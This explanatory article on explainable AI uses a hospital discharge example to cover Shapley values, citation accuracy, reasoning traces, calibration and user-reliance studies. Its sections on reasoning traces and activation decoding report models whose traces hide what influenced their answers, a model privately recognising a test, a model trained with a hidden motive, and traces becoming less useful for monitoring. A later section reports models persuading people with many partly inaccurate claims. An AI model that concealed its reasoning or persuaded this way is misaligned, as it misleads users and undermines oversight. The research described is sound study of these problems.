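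If the four types of patient are equally common, the average risk is 55%. Learning about the surgery first raises the expected risk from 55% to 60%. Learning about it second lowers the expected risk from 65%, the average for people who live alone, to 60%. The two changes cancel out, so surgery's Shapley value is zero. Learning that the patient lives alone raises the expected risk by 10 points if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so living alone has a Shapley value of 5 points, the average of the two.

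The surgery fixes this patient's risk at 60%, and living alone has no effect on it. A nurse who followed the scores would check the wrong entry. If the surgery had been recorded by mistake, the risk should be 70%, but the explanation would give the nurse no reason to check that record.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines an input as relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of facts that guarantees the prediction. It proves that irrelevant inputs can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. These results show that such models exist, but not how common they are in hospitals or banks.

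A defender of Shapley values can reply that the calculation is correct, because living alone does raise the expected risk when nobody knows yet whether the patient has had surgery. But the nurse knows, and wants to find out which entries this prediction depends on. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the expected predictions in it with a quantity based on which sets of facts guarantee the result.

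### Testing faithfulness for a particular use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests conflict because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation is supposed to show about the model. A list of reasons might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. On this view, no test is best for every purpose, but a specific purpose can justify choosing one.

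They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The reasons in a notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their illustration used a profile that was better than most on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the approval threshold is more suitable, because a notice should help applicants see where they fell short.

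The purpose gives less guidance on joint effects. In the loan example, a notice listing the two factors with the highest Shapley values would name missed payments and recent enquiries. Yet correcting the heavy use of credit would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of those. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of removing each one would put credit use on the notice, but it could leave out other reasons. If either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty and both are true, removing one changes nothing, so neither would be listed.

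The discharge nurse uses an explanation mainly to find entries whose correction would change the score. The hospital can test whether the display helps with this by taking past patients' records, changing one entry at a time to the value that would be correct if the recorded one were a mistake, and running the tool again. If the display is faithful, the entries with the largest effects should be at the top. Entries that tend to be wrong together, such as a diagnosis and the resulting clinic visits, should be changed together, which also avoids creating patients unlike any in the training data.

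The hospital can do this test without seeing the model, as long as it can rerun the tool. It has a reason to do the test itself, because a model's owner can make a post hoc explanation misleading.

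## What grounds can a language model give for its advice?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude can read a patient's notes and give advice in ordinary sentences, with reasons. Suppose the discharge nurse asks one whether the patient should get a home visit. It recommends one and gives two reasons: the patient's kidney function has fallen since last month, and a guideline advises early visits in such cases.

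SHAP scores come from a fixed calculation on a model's predictions, so a tester can work out what they should be. No such calculation connects a language model's reasons with its advice. The model generates both by predicting text, and either can be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, therefore use "explanation" to mean text about why an answer is correct, without assuming that the text describes how the model reached that answer.

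The reasons may still be useful, because the nurse can look up the kidney results and the guideline. How much a user can check depends on what the model provides. It can cite sources, write out its reasoning and give a confidence estimate. Developers can also try to translate the network's internal activity into words.

### How a model finds sources to cite

A model without access to documents has to write references from what it learned in training, and it may produce a plausible title for an article that doesn't exist. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this problem by finding documents first and then answering from them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup. Developers divide the documents into passages and convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings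 get similar numbers. The software converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input.

A model given passages to cite can still add a detail from its training data and put a citation after the sentence. A user therefore needs to know whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates these three questions and argues that an ordinary list of references often lets users answer only the first, and not always reliably.

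Estimates of how often models invent sources vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by the models and agents were fabricated. In a test on four cardiology topics, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented articles among the first ten references from any tool. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten articles, or 17% of its references, nine of them on a new and broad topic. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a small test with two prompts, found that the medical tool OpenEvidence invented no articles, while ChatGPT invented more than 80% of its articles. A user can usually detect an invented source by searching for its title.

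### Do the sources support the claims?

Checking support takes longer, because the user has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this check with a program called SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They put 800 common medical questions to seven models and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. Doctors who independently assessed the material confirmed the results.

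Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. If each answer contained five statements and the unsupported ones occurred at random, about 83% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that unsupported statements tend to occur together in the same answers, so a nurse who finds one bad citation has good reason to check the others in that answer.

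Newer systems can run many searches and combine the results into a report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, using another language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A user who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic may not check whether it supports the claim.

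Allowing models to search more made their citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have more material to combine. The level of support also varies by test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an earlier benchmark on which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%.

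### Quotations that a user can check at a glance

A model could save the user time by quoting the sentence that supports each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 invented clinical questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received sections from four clinical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for marked omissions and small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every point of the claim.

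| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-5 Mini had the best result of the 14 models. Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted the guidelines correctly, but its quotations usually supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that a nurse should visit kidney patients within a week and check their potassium, then quote a sentence that mentions only the visit. A nurse in a hurry might see the genuine quotation and accept both pieces of advice.

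For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for quotations that would support the remaining claims. Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had support in the guidelines, so its main fault was quoting too little. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often failed to provide a genuine quotation, which software can detect without medical knowledge. A hospital could have the software hide or mark such claims before a nurse reads them.

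GPT-5 Mini came first in this test, but in Onweller and colleagues' test it had the lowest share of supported claims among the 11 commercial models, at 39%. Writing a short answer from a few guideline sections is very different from writing a report from the open web, so a hospital can't assume that a model that cites well in one system will cite well in another.

### What a good citation leaves open

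A source can support a claim and still be a poor basis for the decision. The guideline may be out of date, or its evidence may come from patients much younger than the patient going home. Clinicians are well placed to notice such problems. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked which sources a model had used and how reliable they were, and that this gave them a sense of security. That feeling is justified only if they also compare the model's claims with the text of the sources, because a model can cite an article in an excellent journal for a claim the article doesn't support.

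A citation does not show what led the model to its advice. The model might recommend the visit because of the patient's age and then cite a guideline on kidney disease. The guideline would be a good reason for the visit, but the nurse would not learn that age had influenced the advice. A citation also does not show how often the model's past advice has been right.

### Reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Because a model predicts each word from the text before it, the trace can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. For example, a model that writes out a long multiplication can use the intermediate results. But the network also does many calculations to predict each word, and these can affect the answer without appearing in the trace.

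To test whether a trace leaves out something important, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

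Hospital notes contain many remarks that could act as hints to the model. Suppose a senior doctor has written that the patient should manage well at home. The model advises against a visit, and its trace covers only the blood results. The nurse might become more confident, thinking that the doctor and the model reached the same conclusion independently. But if the doctor's remark changed the model's answer, the nurse would be counting the doctor's opinion twice.

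Later results depend on which text the researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search that found acknowledgements of a hint in 87.5% of traces from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. Keyword searches are crude, though, because a model may repeat the professor's opinion in its trace and then reject it, or repeat it although it had no effect on the reasoning.

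Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a trace omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. For instance, the hint might lead a model to consider a fact it had overlooked, and that fact might then lead to the answer. A trace that mentioned only the fact would be incomplete, but it would describe a real step in the reasoning. A nurse who wants to know whether the model relied on the doctor's opinion still needs the trace to mention that opinion.

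Researchers can also test a trace by changing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer after someone changes a crucial number in its working, the answer probably did not depend on that number. Such experiments suggest that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the trace, so a good result on arithmetic problems would not show that traces about discharge decisions are faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites evidence that some models settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

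Reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's trace is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can decide without writing out its reasoning can produce a trace that has little to do with how it decided.

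### Can a trace be useful even if it is not faithful?

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Defenders of reasoning traces can argue that the nurse likewise needs a sound argument for the visit, not an account of the model's calculations. This repeats the case for justifiability over transparency, except that a language model can produce a new argument for every patient.

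Suppose the trace states that the patient's kidney function has fallen by a third since last month, that the kidneys remove the patient's new medicine from the body, and that the medicine could therefore build up to a harmful level. It concludes that the patient should have a blood test within a week. The nurse can check the kidney results in the chart, and a pharmacist can confirm how the body removes the medicine. If both claims are correct, the nurse has a good reason to arrange the test, however the network produced the trace.

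This works less well when the conclusion depends on weighing many facts. A proof without gaps establishes its result, but an argument for a home visit can be true in every sentence and still omit the best reason against one, such as a blood test already booked at the kidney clinic. The nurse can find the omission only by knowing the case or reading the notes, and the model was supposed to save the nurse some of that reading.

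A model can also give good reasons for its advice at each visit and still treat some patients unfairly compared with others, like the lender that cited low credit scores only when it rejected Black applicants. The trace is most useful as an argument when the user can check each step and the steps are enough to settle the question.

### Stated confidence

The nurse might also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability it assigns to "B". Users normally see only the finished text. If that text includes "I am 90% sure", the 90% is also predicted text and may not match the internal probability. Like the readmission tool's 70%, the figure is useful only if it is well calibrated.

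*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers, and calls the difference the calibration gap. Suppose a model gives its answers an average probability of 60% and about 60% are right, but people who read its explanations expect 80% to be right. The gap is 20 percentage points. With the models' usual explanations, people tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

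Steyvers and colleagues also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. A user could know roughly how accurate the model is on average and still not know which answers to doubt. This second gap matters more for a nurse who has time to check only two of the day's ten recommendations.

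Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. A developer could therefore have a model write "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low. This helps the nurse only if that confidence is well calibrated for questions about discharge.

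### Turning internal activity into text

Since a model's own text can leave out what influenced its answer, researchers also examine the network directly. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating these lists into sentences. The method uses three copies of the same language model. Researchers record an activation from the original as it processes text. The second copy describes that activation in words, and the third tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.

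The researchers train the second and third copies together to make the reconstructed numbers as close as possible to the originals. A description that omits important information should make reconstruction harder. For example, if the activation reflected a senior doctor's opinion, a description that mentioned only blood results might not be enough to recover the numbers.

However, a good reconstruction does not prove that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase to mean something other than what a human reader would understand by it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative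 during training, and they used other methods to check their main findings.

Some of those findings concern information missing from the model's own text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised the test, although it never wrote this. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked automated auditors to identify it. Auditors using the new method succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools.

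The descriptions can also contain invented details. One listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the original text, but the phrase was not there. A reader can catch this error by checking the text, but an invented detail about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and seeks other evidence before relying on them. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or parts of words for every activation it describes.

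Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and that Anthropic monitors models in use with systems based on such tools. But he does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are mainly useful to developers and auditors. A hospital that rents a closed model has no access to its activations, so its nurses cannot obtain a description of them, let alone check one.

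### How explanations and sources affect reliance

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to the grounds that language models commonly provide. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers prepared the material in advance using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

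| What came with the answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered the most questions correctly, 52.6%, when they had sources alone. When they also had explanations, they answered 51.5% correctly.

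The best display would probably be different for a more accurate system. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the study, they would answer about 74% correctly with both explanations and sources, but only 69% with sources alone, because accepting more right answers would help more than accepting more wrong ones would hurt. Both results are below the 90% they would get by always following Theta, because participants also rejected many right answers. People might behave differently if they knew how accurate the system was.

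Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and links to pages that don't support the answer would probably help less.

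Contradictions in an explanation helped some participants reject wrong answers. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

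These results weaken the case for treating a model's text as an argument that users can check. When responses included no sources, participants rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 out of 7 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and a nurse would know more about patient discharge than these participants knew about trivia. But people often consult a language model because they don't know the answer, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

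### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Language models can be more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, models and champion debaters tried to change people's opinions on British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. In another, a model raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, with participants giving an average of nearly 15 pence more from their £1 bonus.

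The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly detect inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

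Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, which a hospital would not normally do. But a model instructed only to be helpful may also answer a short question with a long list of facts. Most of the effect on participants' opinions had disappeared at a follow-up five to ten months later, but that would not protect a patient whose nurse has to decide the same afternoon.

Feeling convinced by an answer is evidence that it is right only if people feel convinced by right answers more often than by wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an explanation without sources accepted 78.2% of Theta's right answers and 82.8% of its wrong ones. On those questions, a participant's acceptance of an answer was, if anything, a slight reason to doubt it. The nurse would learn more by checking one of the model's claims against the patient's chart.

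## How do researchers test whether users understand and use the grounds?

A hospital that wants to add explanations to its readmission tool could ask nurses whether they like the explanations, check whether nurses can predict the tool's scores, or see whether more home visits go to the right patients. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Three levels of evaluation

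*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels. One level, *application-grounded* evaluation, uses the intended users and their real task. For example, discharge nurses would choose patients for home visits with and without the explanations, and the researchers would compare their choices. This gives strong evidence about that task, but nurses' time is expensive, and a good result in a hospital may not carry over to other settings, such as a bank.

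*Human-grounded* evaluation tests people, often non-experts, on a simplified task. Researchers might show members of the public the readmission formula and ask what risk it gives a patient with kidney disease. Such experiments are cheaper and can include many more participants. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time, but they can't show that nurses would make better decisions.

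In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers score the explanation itself, for example by its length or its result in a deletion test, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when earlier human experiments have shown that the score matters, when a method is still immature, or when experimenting on people would be unethical.

Most researchers stop at scores of this kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for tests only in papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which reported tests with users. Some of the 128 tests were weak because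 they only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

Explanations that score higher on correctness may not help users more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlights were meant to mark the part of the graph behind each decision, and they overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance.

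### Measures of understanding

Baer and colleagues used a common measure called *forward simulation*, in which participants predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, participants say what change to the case would alter the output. Researchers can also ask participants to detect errors. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used all three measures for a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants did best at detecting errors, though those questions had only two possible answers and the others had at least four. Counterfactual questions were difficult and took nearly two minutes each, about twice as long as predictions.

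People can predict a model's output without knowing its rule. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Prediction tasks can also mislead researchers about how people make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. One group predicted the AI's answers and was right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. Another group made the decisions themselves with the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time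 with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can skip it when making a decision.

Of the participants who made decisions with both types of AI, 65% had more trust in the one that listed ingredients, although they missed more of its errors. Ratings of trust and satisfaction may still help predict whether people will pay attention to a system at all.

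### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The accuracy of the final decision is closer to what a hospital cares about, but it can hide large changes in behaviour. Suppose nurses review the records of 100 past patients and judge whether each patient returned within 30 days. A system predicts the same outcome and is right in 80 cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses follow the system when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 78 |
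| Nurses follow the system when it is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 17 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 3 = 81 |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 8/80 = 10% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 12/20 = 60% | 17/20 = 85% |

With explanations, the nurses accept six more right answers but catch five fewer errors, so their accuracy improves only slightly. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, total harm would rise from 44 units (12 × 3 + 8) to 53 (17 × 3 + 2).

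*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a method that separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. Without explanations, the nurses follow 84 of the 100 recommendations. Following 84 at random would give about 70 correct decisions, and the nurses make about 10 more than that because they can tell some good advice from bad. With explanations, they follow 95. Following 95 at random would give 77 correct decisions, and the nurses make only 4 more.

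These figures still don't show whether the system influenced anyone. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer independently. Many researchers therefore ask users to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterward.

Suppose the nurses' first answers were right in 60 of the 80 cases where the system was right and in 10 of the 20 where it was wrong, and that they never changed an answer the system agreed with. Without explanations, they corrected 12 of their 20 mistakes when the system was right and gave up 2 of their 10 correct answers when it was wrong. With explanations, they corrected 18 of the 20 mistakes but gave up 7 of the 10 correct answers.

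Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three views:

- Ten studies took the *traditional* view, which compares the advice with the final decision. It gives the over-reliance rates of 60% and 85%.
- Ten took the *appropriateness* view, which counts only cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of people's mistakes that right advice corrected, which rises from 60% to 90% in the example. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice, which falls from 80% to 30%.
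- Two took the *dominance* view, which asks whether the system's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

The same behaviour can have different names under these views. If a nurse's first answer is wrong and the nurse switches to the system's correct advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If the nurse and the system make the same mistake and the nurse keeps the answer, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view but is excluded under the appropriateness view. Readers therefore can't compare over-reliance rates from two studies without checking how each study defines the term.

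### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of an interpretable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models almost always predicted the same price.

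The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate for it was much too high because the model added the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

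People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-input model with hidden weights. Participants would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. On the invented apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them.

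A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they therefore warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

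The evidence about errors comes from three apartments with too many bathrooms, two of them invented, so people might spot other kinds of mistake more easily with the weights visible. The warning also appeared only where the model was badly wrong, whereas a real system would sometimes flag unusual cases it had predicted correctly. The third experiment also raises a problem for the reliance measures, because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a decision before showing the advice, which may itself make people more careful than they would be at work.

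*Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) later found a similar mix of benefits and harms in a different task, in which participants judged an AI's translations of ordinary questions into database queries. The most detailed explanations helped with hard questions but not with the hardest, and they sometimes seemed to convince people that a wrong output was right.

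### Participants, stakes and comparisons

Laypeople took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A layperson may miss a medical error that a nurse would notice, or may study an explanation that a busy nurse would ignore, so these studies could underestimate or overestimate how well professionals would do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating studies with different groups of users. The groups need to do the same task for their results to be comparable. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested both experts and laypeople, but the experts diagnosed skin diseases and the laypeople played Blackjack, so any difference between them could come from the task.

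Participants also have little to lose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid each participant a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so careful estimates earned nothing extra. People tend to check advice more thoroughly when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, so experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. But nurses who are short of time also have a reason to check advice less thoroughly.

Other experiments lack a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise a study of five anaesthetists who had to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a risk score and a SHAP explanation than with neither, but the score alone might have helped just as much.

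Amarasinghe and colleagues included this comparison in their own experiment, in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, 500 in each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time | Sure of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 76.6% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Data, score and explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 seconds | 27–36% |

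The explanations slowed the analysts down and tended to make them more confident, but not more accurate. Explanations that listed random inputs led to about the same accuracy, 82.7%. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would have wrongly attributed the score's benefits to the explanations.

An earlier study with the same analysts had concluded that explanations improved accuracy, but half its purchases were fraudulent, compared with a real rate of 15%, and it treated all errors as equally costly. At the real rate, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions and found that explanations made no significant difference. However, their study had only three analysts, who always saw the explanations in the last stage, so practice may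 have affected the results.

### Could participants have found the best answer?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out a better one. The best decision is the one with the highest expected score given what the person knows, even if it turns out badly. For example, someone who takes an umbrella when rain is likely has decided well even if it stays dry.

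In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If *p* is the probability of a delay, booking is better when

0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* > −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*,

which means when *p* is below about 36%.

Suppose a system detects 80% of delays, gives a false alarm for 20% of punctual flights, and predicts that this flight will be late. If 10% of all flights are late, the system flags 8 late flights and 18 punctual ones out of every 100. The probability of a delay is then 8/26, or 31%, and the participant should book. If half of all flights are late, the probability is 80% and the participant should not book. Participants who don't know how common delays are can't tell which answer is better, so a researcher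 has no basis for calling either answer a mistake.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their argument applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. Later studies may be better designed.

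The usual measure of over-reliance has the same weakness. If a nurse knows only that a system is right 80% of the time and has no other information about the patients, the most accurate policy is to follow it every time, yet the nurse's over-reliance would then be measured as 100%.

Real nurses have other information, and researchers can't put all of it into the instructions. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each participant's own prediction first and treating the task as a choice between that prediction and the system's. They also accept that a randomised experiment can show that a display changed people's decisions, even if participants lacked the information to find the best decision. So Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' comparison of people who saw the weights with people who didn't is still informative, but it can't show how far either group fell short of the best possible estimates.

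## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

People who see a system's predictions with explanations usually decide better than people who get no help, but most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks, in which people sort cases into categories. About 4,600 participants took part in comparisons between explained predictions and no help, and about 7,700 in comparisons between explained predictions and predictions alone.

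The experiments used different tasks, so a gain of five percentage points might be large in one and trivial in another. Haag therefore expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose nurses without a tool judge 70% of patients correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of the nurses score between 60% and 80%. A standardised difference of 0.5 would then mean that nurses with the tool average 75%.

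| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
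| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

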